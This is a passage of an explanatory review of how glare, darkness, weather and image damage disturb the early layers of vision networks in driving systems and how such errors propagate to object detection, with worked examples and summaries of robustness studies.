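# Errors in learned low-level vision in driving systems and their effect on object recognition

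## How a driving camera's image becomes edges, objects and actions

Low-level vision is the part of image processing that detects simple local patterns, such as edges, contrast, colour and texture, before any object is identified. In cars with driver assistance or automated driving, cameras send images to neural networks whose first layers learn their responses to these patterns from training images, rather than having them programmed by engineers. The car relies on these low-level features to recognise anything by camera, such as a van, a pedestrian or a lane line. Low sun, darkness, flashing lights or an unusual surface can weaken or shift the responses, or trigger them where nothing is there. The car may then fail to brake for a real object, brake for one that does not exist, or steer wrongly.

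Experimenters study such errors by damaging images on purpose and measuring what changes inside a network or in its output. Crash investigators work backwards from a collision, usually without being able to see what happened inside the network. Both deal with the same chain of processing, which is easiest to follow with a single frame in which a car approaches a junction in low sun and a pale van stands across the lane in front of a dark hedge.

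### From light to numbers

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) divides a vehicle camera into lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image signal processor. The lens focuses light on the sensor, a silicon chip with millions of light-sensitive sites. During the exposure, each site accumulates charge in proportion to the photons that hit it, and a converter turns the charge into a number. The sites cannot tell colours apart, so a mosaic of tiny colour filters covers them. In each two-by-two block, two sites receive green light, one receives red and one receives blue. The image signal processor then estimates the missing colours at each pixel from its neighbours, reduces noise, sharpens the picture and corrects lens distortion. Some of the edge content in the finished image therefore comes from this processing.

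Strong light disturbs this process through saturation and flare. A saturated pixel has reached its maximum value, 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image, and records no further differences in light. Flare is stray light from a bright source that scatters inside the lens. Ceccarelli and Secci describe it as coloured spots along a line, which hide the detail beneath them. It can also spread as a pale veil over much of the picture. Saturation and flare often occur together. In *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework*, a scheme for tracing perception failures to the camera, the surroundings or the target, Williams (2025) describes glare as sunlight that shines into a camera and saturates the image.

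### What a filter does to an edge

The network first applies convolution to the image. A small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image, and at each position the computer multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds the products. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) gives (−1, 0, 1) as the simplest filter for measuring how brightness changes from left to right. At each pixel, this filter subtracts the value of the left-hand neighbour from the value of the right-hand one.

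A row of four pixels crosses the rear edge of the van, with values of 200 and 200 on the pale bodywork and 60 and 60 on the hedge. At both the second and third pixels, the filter gives 60 − 200 = −140. The minus sign means that brightness falls from left to right, and 140 is the size of the change. A mirror-image filter, (1, 0, −1), gives +140, and trained networks commonly contain both versions.

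Stray light that raises every pixel equally cancels in the subtraction, so the edge stays at 140 as long as no pixel reaches the camera's maximum of 255. With 150 units of stray light, the van's pixels would be at 350 and the hedge's at 210, but the camera records the van's as 255, and the edge shrinks to 45. With 200 units, both are recorded as 255 and the edge disappears.

Before passing a response on, a network layer also adds a learned constant and sets negative results to zero. Together, these steps act as a cut-off. With a cut-off of 50, the layer subtracts 50 from the response and passes on only what remains above zero.

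| Stray light | Pixel row after clipping at 255 | Size of edge | Output with a cut-off of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200, 200, 60, 60 | 140 | 90 |
| 50 | 250, 250, 110, 110 | 140 | 90 |
| 150 | 255, 255, 210, 210 | 45 | 0 |
| 200 | 255, 255, 255, 255 | 0 | 0 |

When stray light is between 55 and 195 units, the size of the edge is 195 minus the stray light, so the edge falls below the filter's cut-off once stray light exceeds 145 units. Between 145 and 195 units, the picture still contains the edge and a person looking at the recording might well see it, but the filter outputs nothing.

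A shorter exposure helps only up to a point. In the case with 150 units of stray light, halving the exposure puts the van at 175 and the hedge at 105, so nothing saturates and the edge of 70 passes the cut-off. Reducing the exposure to a quarter leaves an edge of 35, which fails. The edge also fails in a dark scene with no stray light, where a quarter of the original light puts the van at 50 and the hedge at 15, again a difference of 35. The arithmetic simplifies a real camera, since pixel values do not rise in strict proportion to light, and networks rescale their input before the first layer. The order of events is still realistic, with the ceiling removing part of the difference before the cut-off removes the rest.

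### Why the filters come out this way

Training starts from random weights. The computer compares the network's output with the correct answer, calculates how to change each weight slightly to reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats this over many images. Although the network isn't explicitly trained to find edges, Birchfield notes that the filters in its first layer often come to detect edges and blobs, whatever the task.

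In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) studied what convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which are built from such filters, learn in their first layer and why. They measured how strongly the first-layer filters together respond to coarse, medium and fine patterns. Networks of the same design that started from different random weights ended training with almost the same response profile, strongest at medium scale. The correlations between these profiles were 0.97 to 0.99, while their correlation with the profile of the untrained filters was close to zero.

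Two tests by Chowers and Weiss suggest that such filters are not simply the best ones for recognising objects. In the first, they froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the rest. Deep networks performed almost as well as before, because later layers learned to make up for the poor filters. In the second, they trained networks on randomly assigned labels, so there were no objects to recognise, and the filters still had nearly the same profile (correlations of 0.90 to 0.96).

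Their own explanation rests on the statistics of photographs. For a simplified network without cut-offs they derived the sensitivity *e* of the first layer to a pattern whose strength in the training images is λ, after *t* training steps of size η:

*e* ∝ λ · |1 − (1 − ηλ²)^*t*| / (η²λ²)

Early in training *e* grows with λ, so the filters respond most to the strongest pattern, which in photographs is uniform brightness because neighbouring pixels are mostly alike. After many steps the term between the bars approaches 1 and *e* becomes proportional to 1/λ, so the filters suppress what neighbouring pixels have in common and bring out their differences. Real training stops somewhere in between, which fits the peak at medium scale. The formula describes sensitivity to scale but does not give the shape of any single filter, and the networks in question classified photographs rather than traffic.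 Still, it makes the edge filters look like a by-product of ordinary images and ordinary training, so there is little reason to expect driving networks to lack them.

The frozen-layer test is also relevant to glare. Later layers can learn to compensate for bad early responses if those responses are present during training. A network trained on clear images has weights suited to clear images, and those weights do not change when the car encounters glare.

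### From features to a decision

Low-level errors take three forms. A missing response is an edge in the scene that produces no output, as with the van at 150 units of stray light. A spurious response is an output where the scene has no edge. If flare covers half of an evenly grey road surface and raises that half from 60 to 210, the flare's border produces a response of 150, stronger than the van's real outline. Noise in dark images can also produce spurious responses. In Birchfield's demonstration of a classical edge detector, low thresholds let speckle through as false edges, while high ones remove faint but genuine detail. A displaced response is a real edge detected in the wrong place. Adding 140 units of light to only the third pixel of the row changes the row to 200, 200, 200, 60, which leaves the edge as strong as before but one pixel too far to the right.

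Deeper layers apply the same operation to the output of earlier ones. A filter in the second layer combines neighbouring edge responses and can respond to a corner or a stripe. Each layer draws on a wider patch of the image than the one before it, until some responses cover a wheel or the outline of a whole vehicle. The layers that turn the image into features, before the network labels any object, are called the backbone. The early layers are the first layers of the backbone, which cover small patches. Networks differ in how much they rely on texture and shape.

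The detector is the network that turns features into boxes around objects, each with a class and a confidence score from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). Software then discards every box that scores below the detection threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a van scores 0.8 in clear light. If glare weakens part of the van's outline and its score drops to 0.45, the software discards its box, even though the score fell by less than half.

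The remaining detections go to the tracker, which links detections of the same object across frames. Trackers commonly require several detections before confirming an object, which can delay the response to a real object that is detected only intermittently. They also keep a confirmed object for a few frames after detections stop, so they can follow it through a brief gap. The planner uses the tracked objects to choose the vehicle's path and speed.

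Recognition errors, unlike low-level ones, concern objects. The system can fail to report a real object (a miss) or report one that is not there (a ghost). A low-level error may cause a different kind of recognition error, or none. For example, a false edge across a van may break up its outline and cause a miss, while a missing edge may cause no recognition error because the wheels and windows are enough to identify the van. An error can grow relative to the signal as it passes through later stages (amplification), or disappear because a later stage ignores or corrects it (masking).

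Older tests by Ceccarelli and Secci show how much camera faults can impair detection. They altered street images from KITTI, a public collection recorded in Karlsruhe, and ran six detectors on them. They measured average precision, a percentage that combines how many of the real cars a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. Artificial flare lowered it from 87% to 60% for the least affected of the four single-camera detectors and from 89% to 57% for the most affected. The two stereo detectors, which compare images from two cameras, lost at most 13 percentage points, but only one of their cameras had flare.

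Detectors did far worse when edges were displaced by chromatic aberration, in which the lens bends colours by different amounts, so that an edge lands at slightly different pixels in red, green and blue. The milder of two simulated levels, without added blur, cut one detector's score from 87% to 23% on images full of edges. Under the same fault, a stereo detector kept 80% precision for boxes in the flat image, but its precision for boxes in three-dimensional space fell from 58% to 2%. Such a drop would be expected in a system that calculates distance from small shifts between two views. These detectors date from 2020 or earlier and were trained with little or no colour variation, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current cars.

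All this assumes a modular system, which produces an object list that engineers can record and check. An end-to-end system uses a single network to go from the image to a path or to steering and braking, and it need not produce an object list. Ceccarelli and Secci also tested an end-to-end system in the driving simulator CARLA. At every step it received one small camera image and the car's speed, and it output five points on the road ahead, which a simple controller converted into steering, throttle and brake. The test was closed-loop, meaning that the system drove the car and its errors changed what the camera recorded next. In 150 trips with clean images the car had four collisions. Blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens were among the most harmful faults, and most collisions happened in turns.

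The terms "miss" and "ghost" have no direct meaning for such a network because it produces no list of objects to check. If the car fails to stop for the van, a researcher can still ask whether some internal response represented the van and then disappeared.

### Hazards without a broken part

In the van example, every component works as designed. The lens is clean, the sensor clips at 255 as it should, and the network applies its weights without error. ISO 26262, the older safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers only malfunctions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) addresses cases like this one in a separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, which identifies functions that use machine learning as an area where the problem matters.

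The standard's central term is functional insufficiency, a gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's range, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it. A triggering condition is a specific circumstance of the driving scenario. In ISO's example, the automatic emergency braking of a car on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The limit is the low accuracy of perception, and the triggering condition is whatever in the situation led to the confusion. For the van, the limit is the combination of the pixel ceiling and the learned cut-off, and the trigger is low sun. The same limit is present on cloudy days but does no harm without the trigger.

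Whether a limitation in the camera causes harm also depends on the rest of the car. If braking depends on the camera alone, the limitation leads directly to the hazard, and ISO calls it a single-point insufficiency. If a radar can also trigger braking, the hazard arises only when the radar has a limitation too, and the camera's is then a multiple-point insufficiency.

The same scheme applies to ghosts. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of unintended braking, which can cause a collision from behind. The example treats the risk as acceptable if the system brakes without cause no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The limit is calculated by dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of such collisions. This is strict because most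 needless braking doesn't lead to a crash, but it is also generous because the count includes some collisions that emergency braking cannot prevent. The standard also requires developers to search for limits and triggers, change or restrict the function where necessary, test known and unknown scenarios, and monitor the system after release. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists a second edition of the standard as having been a working draft since July 2026.

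### Which stage failed?

The two standards divide faults by cause, which an observer often does not know. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), which classifies faults in outward-facing sensors, assigns hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262 and environmental ones, such as glare and low sun, to ISO 21448. But a scratched lens and a low sun can erase the same edge and cause the system to miss the same object.

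Several different failures could explain why the car drove on in the van case, and an outside observer could not tell them apart. The pixels may have saturated, or they may have recorded a weak edge that fell below a cut-off in an early layer. The early layers may have worked and a deeper one failed, perhaps because training had included few vans at that angle. The detector may have found the van with a score just under the threshold, the tracker may have waited one frame too long, or the planner may have received the detection and selected the wrong action. Each failure needs a different repair. Williams gives a real example, a photograph in which the widely used detector YOLOv8 missed a car in haze, and says only that motion blur, headlight glare and low light may have been the cause.

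A car's correct behaviour does not show that its sensors are working properly. In Ceccarelli and Secci's simulator, the car completed some straight trips with an entirely black image because it rolled forward and nothing was in its way. Possenti and colleagues point out that when several sensors work together, their combination can mask the degradation of one without revealing which one is degraded.

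Deliberately adding a fault such as flare solves part of the problem, because the experimenter knows the cause. Possenti and colleagues have released 94 routines that inject such faults and label every affected frame. The labels show where the error entered the processing chain, but not which later stage failed. Finding that stage requires examining the layers' responses, the scores before the threshold is applied and the tracker's list. A weak early response that accompanies a missed object may not have caused the miss, since later layers might have compensated for it. A stronger test is to restore that response, leave everything else unchanged and check whether the system now detects the object. This requires the original frame and the network's weights, and in most cases only the manufacturer has both.

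## A layer-by-layer study of object detectors on damaged images

Anyone can run a clean and a damaged copy of an image through a public detector and compare its internal responses at each depth. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) does this for six families of open-vocabulary detectors: RegionCLIP, GLIP, FIBER, MM-Grounding-DINO, GLEE and YOLO-World. An open-vocabulary detector receives a text prompt with each image and outputs boxes for the objects named in the prompt. These are general-purpose research models rather than production car software, but they too have a backbone followed by detection layers. Between the two, an enhancer refines the features with a few more layers, and a fusion network combines them with the text.

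### How much each detector loses

The main test images came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects in 80 categories. Pathak and colleagues damaged them with pixelation, turbulence and motion blur. For pixelation, they shrank each image and enlarged it again. At severity 3 they shrank it by a factor of eight, so an object 32 pixels wide kept only four samples across its width. The turbulence imitates the shimmer of hot air, and the motion blur imitates movement during the exposure. The researchers left the text prompts unchanged.

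They scored each detector by mean average precision, which is average precision averaged over the object classes, and compared the two scores with this formula:

relative robustness = 1 − (clean score − damaged score) / clean score

Relative robustness is a detector's score on damaged images divided by its score on clean ones. GLIP-L, the large version of GLIP, scored 51.23 on clean images and 34.20 on pixelated ones, so its relative robustness is 0.67. Across more than 40 versions of the six detectors, the values for pixelation ranged from 0.14 to 0.88.

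| Detector | Backbone | Clean score | Pixelation | Turbulence | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLEE-Pro | EVA-02 (transformer) | 61.96 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| GLEE-Plus | Swin-L (transformer) | 60.44 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| MM-Grounding-DINO-L | Swin-L (transformer) | 53.00 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| GLIP-L | Swin-L (transformer) | 51.23 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GLIP-T | Swin-T (transformer) | 46.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
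| GLEE-Lite | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 54.96 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| YOLO-World-S | YOLOv8-S (convolutional) | 37.50 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

The three detectors with a Swin-L backbone differ in their other parts and in their training, yet their values lie within 0.04 of one another. The three GLEE models share a design and a training scheme but have different backbones, and their values differ much more. Pathak and colleagues conclude that the backbone largely determines robustness. Training still has some effect, since an earlier training stage of GLEE-Plus kept 0.82 of its score under pixelation, against 0.69 for the version in the table. Robustness also correlated with detector size, with coefficients of 0.68 to 0.78. The large transformers are also deeper than the small ones, so the comparison cannot cleanly separate the effect of size from that of depth.

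Relative robustness, the ratio of a detector's score on damaged images to its score on clean ones, can be high even when the detector is poor. One version of FIBER, retrained to find objects from short descriptions, scored only 15.5 on clean images and 10.9 on pixelated ones. Its relative robustness of 0.70 is higher than the 0.62 of the original FIBER, which found far more objects on both kinds of image.

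Detectors lost the largest share of their score on small objects (under 32 by 32 pixels) and a smaller share on large ones (over 96 by 96). They were very robust when an image contained only one object. Both size and crowding therefore make a distant pedestrian in a busy street harder to detect. Rewording the prompts to mention low resolution made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because describing the damage does not restore the missing detail.

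### Where clean and damaged features part

The backbones of GLIP, MM-Grounding-DINO and the larger GLEE models are vision transformers, which cut the image into small patches and represent each one as a list of numbers. In every block, a step called self-attention updates each patch's list with a weighted mixture of the lists from other patches, so information can travel further across the image in one step than it can through a small filter. Pathak and colleagues recorded the features after the second and fourth blocks, at a later intermediate stage, and after the last block, which is the 12th or 24th depending on the model.

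After the early blocks, the features of clean and heavily pixelated images formed separate groups. Deeper in the backbone, the groups overlapped more. The enhancer left the overlap about the same. The fusion network, which exchanges information between coarse and fine features and with the text, increased it. Backbones of similar depth showed similar patterns even in different detectors, which fits their similar losses.

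Pathak and colleagues infer from this that early layers are the most vulnerable to damage. But they took their earliest measurement after two blocks had already mixed information between patches, so it describes the early backbone in general and does not isolate the responses of single edge filters.

The evidence also consists of plots. Each feature is a long list of numbers, which a method called UMAP reduces to a point on a flat plot, so that features with similar lists mostly land near each other. Pathak and colleagues repeated the plots with a related method, t-SNE, but did not measure overlap numerically. Distances between groups on such plots have no fixed scale, and flattening can hide differences in the full lists.

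Clear separation on a plot suggests that the features differ between clean and damaged images, but it does not establish that the detector has lost anything it needs. If haze added 10 to every feature, the two groups would lie apart, but a later layer that responds only to differences between features would give the same output as before. Overlap does not establish that the useful information remains, because a layer that produced identical numbers for every image would show perfect overlap and be useless for detecting objects.

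In BDD-100K, a collection of driving scenes labelled by weather and time of day, Pathak and colleagues found that the features of overcast images separated clearly from the rest, while those of snow and rain images hardly did. Yet GLIP-T, before any training on these scenes, performed better on the overcast images, scoring 47.4 compared with 43.7 on snow and 41.7 on rain. The scenes differ in content as well as weather, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a plot of feature separation may not show how much accuracy a detector loses.

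*Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern after comparing how much image damage changes a model's features with how much it changes the model's decision about a hazard. The two were correlated, but motion blur and blocked views changed decisions far more than the feature changes would suggest. JPEG compression changed the features substantially but affected decisions less.

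Studies also disagree about the first layer. *PISA* (2026), a method for adapting detectors during use, takes its features from the first convolution of a ResNet-50 because they barely change when noise corrupts the image. The paper reports that deeper features are even more robust but lose much of the visual detail. *PISA*'s evidence also comes largely from visual comparison, and it concerns a different network and different damage, so both findings could be correct. If the deeper features overlap because they have discarded detail, the overlap would not help the detector recognise a small object.

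Deep features do not always survive image damage either. *HOLE* (2025), a tool for analysing clusters in the full feature space, counts the groups directly instead of relying on a flat plot. In the 11th layer of a vision transformer, small photographs from ten classes formed 33 groups when clean and 128 under the strongest noise. A measure of how well each class stayed together fell from 0.87 to 0.37. Light fog had almost no effect.

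### The arithmetic of a growing error

Amplification can be calculated if the error is small enough for each layer to act on it in proportion. Let *g*₁ be the factor by which the first layer changes the size of the error, *g*₂ the factor for the second, and so on. These factors are the layers' local gains, and after *L* layers

final error = *g*₁ × *g*₂ × … × *g*ₗ × initial error

where *g*ₗ is the gain of the last layer. If all eight layers of a network have a gain of 1.2, the error grows by 1.2⁸, or 4.3 times. With a gain of 0.9 it shrinks to 0.43 of its original size. A modest difference in each layer therefore makes a tenfold difference at the end.

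Whether the outcome changes depends on the margin, the distance between the result and the point at which the decision would flip. The van in the earlier example scored 0.8 against a detection threshold of 0.5, so its margin is 0.3. Suppose an early error is equivalent to 0.1 on the confidence scale. At a gain of 1.2, it grows to 0.43, and the van falls below the threshold if the error lowers the score. At a gain of 0.9, it shrinks to 0.043, and the van is still detected with a score of about 0.76.

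Gains in a real network vary with the layer, the image and the error. They can also change abruptly, falling to zero when a filter response drops below its cut-off. Multiplying the gains therefore describes the effect of slight noise better than that of a saturated patch of sky.

A layer scales the useful signal as well as the error, so one that doubles both leaves their ratio unchanged. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, used this to explain why calculations based on each layer's largest possible gain can be far too pessimistic. Such calculations assume that the error always takes the form that the layer amplifies most. But training tends to give the strongest gains to patterns that carry the signal, while random noise spreads over all patterns.

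Take a layer with ten independent patterns, one with a gain of 2 and nine with a gain of 0.5. A signal in the strong pattern doubles. Random noise spread evenly over all ten comes out at

√((2² + 9 × 0.5²) / 10) = 0.79

times its original size. Relative to the signal, it has shrunk to 0.79 / 2, or about 0.4, even though the layer's largest gain is 2. This reasoning gives less reassurance about flare. The border of a flare patch is itself an edge, the kind of pattern to which trained filters respond strongly, so a layer may amplify it along with the real outlines.

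Convolution at first limits an error to nearby positions. With a filter of three by three pixels that moves one pixel at a time, a single wrong pixel can affect nine positions in the next layer, 25 after two such layers, and 289 after eight. In a fully connected layer, it can affect every output at once because every output uses every input. Altinses and Schwung (2026) proved the corresponding result for layers with random, independent weights in *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning*. If an input error has size δ and the weights have variance σ², the expected squared error over *M* outputs of a fully connected layer is *M*σ²δ². For one wrong pixel in a convolutional layer, the number of outputs that use that pixel replaces *M*.

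Because convolution is local, a flare patch on the left of the image cannot immediately disturb the features of a pedestrian on the right. Locality doesn't help with a pedestrian under the patch, where the error stays concentrated, or with pixelation and darkness, which affect the whole image from the start. In a transformer, self-attention can spread an error across a much larger area within one block.

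### Early errors do not always grow

Older theory supports the idea that early errors grow as they pass through a network. In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks*, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017) moved an input along a curve and measured the length of the resulting curve in each layer of a network with random weights. For wide layers with the common activation function that sets negative values to zero, they derived a lower bound on this length that grows roughly as σ^*d*, where *d* is the number of layers and σ sets the spread of the weights. When σ exceeds 1, small differences between inputs therefore grow exponentially with depth. Pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring responses in a single number, shortened the curve.

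Experiments on trained networks also made the first layers seem fragile. Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, deleted random connections from AlexNet, an early image classifier. The intact network had the correct class among its top five answers for 79% of images. Deleting half the connections into the first convolutional layer cut that to 27%, while the same damage to any of the last three convolutional layers left it at 71% or more. This shows how much later layers depend on the first one. Deleting connections differs from glare, however, because it distorts every image and takes away the filters themselves.

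In *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026) tested how noise affects small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with up to three hidden layers of 20 units. Noise added to the output of an earlier layer reduced accuracy more than the same noise in a later one. They attribute this to the weights that follow, which increase the variance of the noise when their combined factors exceed 1. Each unit's activation function, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, suppressed part of the noise in its input.

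Larger trained networks behave differently. Arora and colleagues injected random noise at one layer of VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier. The noise was 10% of the size of that layer's input, and its relative size fell rapidly in the layers above.

*Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (Tarawneh, 2026) compared networks of different depths by adding noise to the weights and responses throughout each network. In plain fully connected networks, the disturbance at the output grew roughly with the square root of depth. In standard convolutional networks and vision transformers, it stayed level or fell slightly, though some less common designs amplified it. Part of the growth in the plain networks occurs because each extra layer adds its own noise, whereas damage to an image enters only once, at the input.

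In a separate measurement, Tarawneh tracked only the error that each layer inherits from earlier ones, which is closer to the image case. Plain fully connected networks multiplied this error by 1.01 to 1.05 per layer, while networks trained with noise multiplied it by 0.96 to 0.98. Over eight layers, the error would grow to between 1.1 and 1.5 times its original size in the plain networks and shrink to between 0.72 and 0.85 times in those trained with noise. The per-layer factors are much closer to 1 than the 1.2 and 0.9 in the worked example.

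A network's average margin also predicted its noise tolerance less well than expected. Tarawneh used the training labels to change the typical margin by up to a factor of five, but the amount of noise the networks could tolerate changed by no more than 16%. A single decision still flips only when the error exceeds its margin.

Pathak and colleagues saw greater overlap in deep layers, which agrees with this newer evidence. Early errors do not always grow, but the detectors in their study still lost a third or more of their score in many cases. An error can shrink relative to the features of the whole image while a small object disappears. Once pixelation has reduced a pedestrian to a few samples, low gain in the later layers does not restore the missing outline.

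### Repairing the early layers

If damage mainly disturbs early responses, retraining the first layers might be enough. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tested this on an image classifier trained on clean photographs. They retrained one block of layers at a time on a small set of labelled, corrupted images, keeping the rest frozen. Retraining only the first block beat retraining the whole network by almost three percentage points on average. For other kinds of change, later layers were the better choice. Retraining middle layers worked best when the classes contained new kinds of object, and retraining the last layer worked best when the link between features and labels had changed.

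The van's edge helps to explain the result. Halving the exposure reduced the edge from 140 to 70. A first-layer filter with doubled weights would output 140 again, and every later layer would receive the same values as before. Retraining all the layers on a small set of images could instead overwrite knowledge that was still correct. The advantage shrank as Lee and colleagues supplied more training images. The repair also works only if the information survives in the pixels. If stray light has pushed both van and hedge to 255, new weights can't recover the difference between them.

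Adapting all layers was riskiest when the network adapted without labels, adjusting itself to each incoming image and keeping the changes. On corrupted images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the original network was right 46.5% of the time. Adapting the first block raised this to 49.0%, while adapting all layers reduced it to 1.8%.

Although retraining early layers can work, later layers may also be able to repair the damage. When Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer at random weights, the later layers learned to compensate. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) found that networks retrained on blurred or noisy images gave the correct class about the same probability as the original network did in the early layers, and a higher probability only in the middle to late layers. The late layers may have done the repair, or the early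 layers may have produced better features that became useful for naming the class only later in the network.

Pathak and colleagues built their own repair by making two small additions to GLIP-T, leaving the original weights frozen. One addition is a 32-by-32 grid of trainable values, resized to fit each layer of the backbone and added to its features. The other is a single self-attention step that exchanges information between layers. Together they have 2.41 million trainable values, compared with 231.76 million for retraining the entire detector. The researchers trained these additions on BDD-100K, then tested the detector on that dataset and on others it had not been trained on.

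| Test images | Before training | Whole detector retrained | Small additions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-100K, all conditions | 31.4 | 66.4 | 55.2 |
| DAWN, real bad weather | 33.8 | 36.0 | 36.1 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, artificial fog | 21.4 | 26.9 | 28.2 |
| Virtual KITTI 2, rendered streets | 20.9 | 31.6 | 29.9 |
| COCO, everyday photographs | 46.6 | 3.0 | 33.4 |

The BDD-100K scores are based on a more lenient rule for counting a box as correct, so they are not comparable with the other rows. The detector lost nearly all of its ability to find everyday objects after full retraining, but kept most of it with the small additions.

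The large gain on BDD-100K is weak evidence that the added values repair damaged features. The gain was 23.4 points in partly cloudy weather, 24.4 in rain and 18.9 in fog, so it was not especially large in bad weather. Many of the traffic classes had been rare in GLIP's earlier training, and the detector may mostly have learned what riders and traffic signs look like. Pathak and colleagues acknowledge that, with retrained detectors, they cannot tell robustness from familiarity with the images. DAWN is a better test because its images show real bad weather and come from an unfamiliar collection, and the gain there was 2.3 points. The design also does not isolate the role of the early layers, because the added values act throughout the backbone.

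A later method, described by Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026) in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, adds small trainable corrections to a frozen backbone. Training brings the features of a damaged image closer to those of a cleaner version at each layer, and a penalty discourages changes to images that need no correction. One variant needs no clean images because it learns from pairs in which one copy is more damaged than the other. This would suit road recordings, which seldom come with a clean duplicate. During use, only the strength of each correction changes. On heavily corrupted small photographs from 100 classes, this variant raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 61.6% to 74.9%. Sabour and colleagues tested classification, so we don't yet know how much the method helps a detector find small objects on a road.

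Other approaches retrain a driving model on corrupted images or clean the picture before it reaches the detector.

### Clear-day detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness

Artificial damage has a known cause and a matching clean image, but real weather changes many things at once. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD-100K. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on fog, rain, snow and night images from ACDC, another driving dataset. The scores are mean average precision, from 0 to 1, and the remaining columns give the percentage lost relative to clear weather.

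| Detector | Clear score | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Night lowered every detector's score the most, and fog barely lowered the scores at all. Averaged over the four conditions, the detectors kept between 69% and 80% of their clear-weather score. Pathak and colleagues had found that detectors with higher clean scores are usually more robust. Faster R-CNN was an exception, with the second-lowest score in clear weather but the largest share of it kept in the other conditions.

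At night, scores fell by 22% to 34% for cars, 35% to 49% for people, and 73% to 91% for buses and trucks. The figures for large vehicles are based on only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Each of the three YOLO models found five of the trucks, so one more detection would have raised the share of trucks it found by almost five percentage points.

Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to poor light and visibility. But the clear and bad-weather images come from different collections, and the study has no clear-weather score on ACDC. Buses lost more than half their score in rain with every detector, while cars lost 6% to 8% with most of them. Differences between the collections in how buses or streets look may partly explain this gap. The experiment also records only the detectors' outputs, so it cannot show whether the errors began with lost edges in the early layers or with deeper layers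 that had never learned how vehicles look in the dark.

The type of error depended on the detector. Darkness mainly caused YOLOv8m to miss people. It found 54% of them in clear daylight and 32% at night, but the share of its person detections that were correct rose slightly, from 74% to 78%. Faster R-CNN found 69% of the cars at night, down from 81% in daylight, but the share of its car detections that were correct fell from 48% to 18%. The incorrect detections can include boxes where there is no car as well as badly placed boxes around real cars.

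Confidence scores did not always reveal the problem. Mahin and colleagues compared the detectors' confidence with how often their detections were correct. The average gap stayed below 0.03 in all conditions for the YOLO models, but for DETR it rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. Even for the YOLO models, the gap was measured only on the boxes they reported. If a detector misses a pedestrian entirely, there is no box to score, so a system that monitors confidence scores would not detect the miss.

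## Texture and shape as cues for recognising road scenes

A detector that misses a person at night may have lost the person's outline or the pattern or colour of their clothing. How much each loss matters depends on which cues the network learned to use. Training strengthens any response that helps to predict the correct label, so a network may learn to recognise a zebra crossing by its stripes, a van by its outline and a stop sign by its red colour. These cues nearly always occur together in ordinary daylight photographs, so a high test score doesn't show which ones the network used.

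On the road, light and materials can change one cue and leave the others intact. Low sun can wash out the grain of asphalt while the kerb remains visible, darkness removes most colour, and reflective strips on a jacket can break up a human outline. A network that depends mainly on the altered cue may fail, even though another cue would still identify the object. Texture means a small pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur or gravel, and shape means the arrangement of an object's contours. Both depend on edge responses, so damage to the early layers can disturb either.

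### The cue-conflict experiment

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether networks and people rely more on texture or shape to recognise objects. Their images combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Answering "cat" indicated reliance on shape, and answering "elephant" indicated reliance on texture.

Geirhos and colleagues made the images by style transfer, which uses a trained network to repaint one picture in the manner of another. It preserves the layout of features in the cat photograph and copies statistics from the elephant picture. These statistics record which features occur together but not where, so the wrinkles of the skin carry over while the trunk and legs mostly do not. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that Geirhos and colleagues had first considered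 purer images, such as sketches, but these differed too much from the photographs on which standard networks had trained. The final test used 1,280 of the 7,680 possible pairings of 160 shape images with 48 texture images, drawn from 16 classes.

The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

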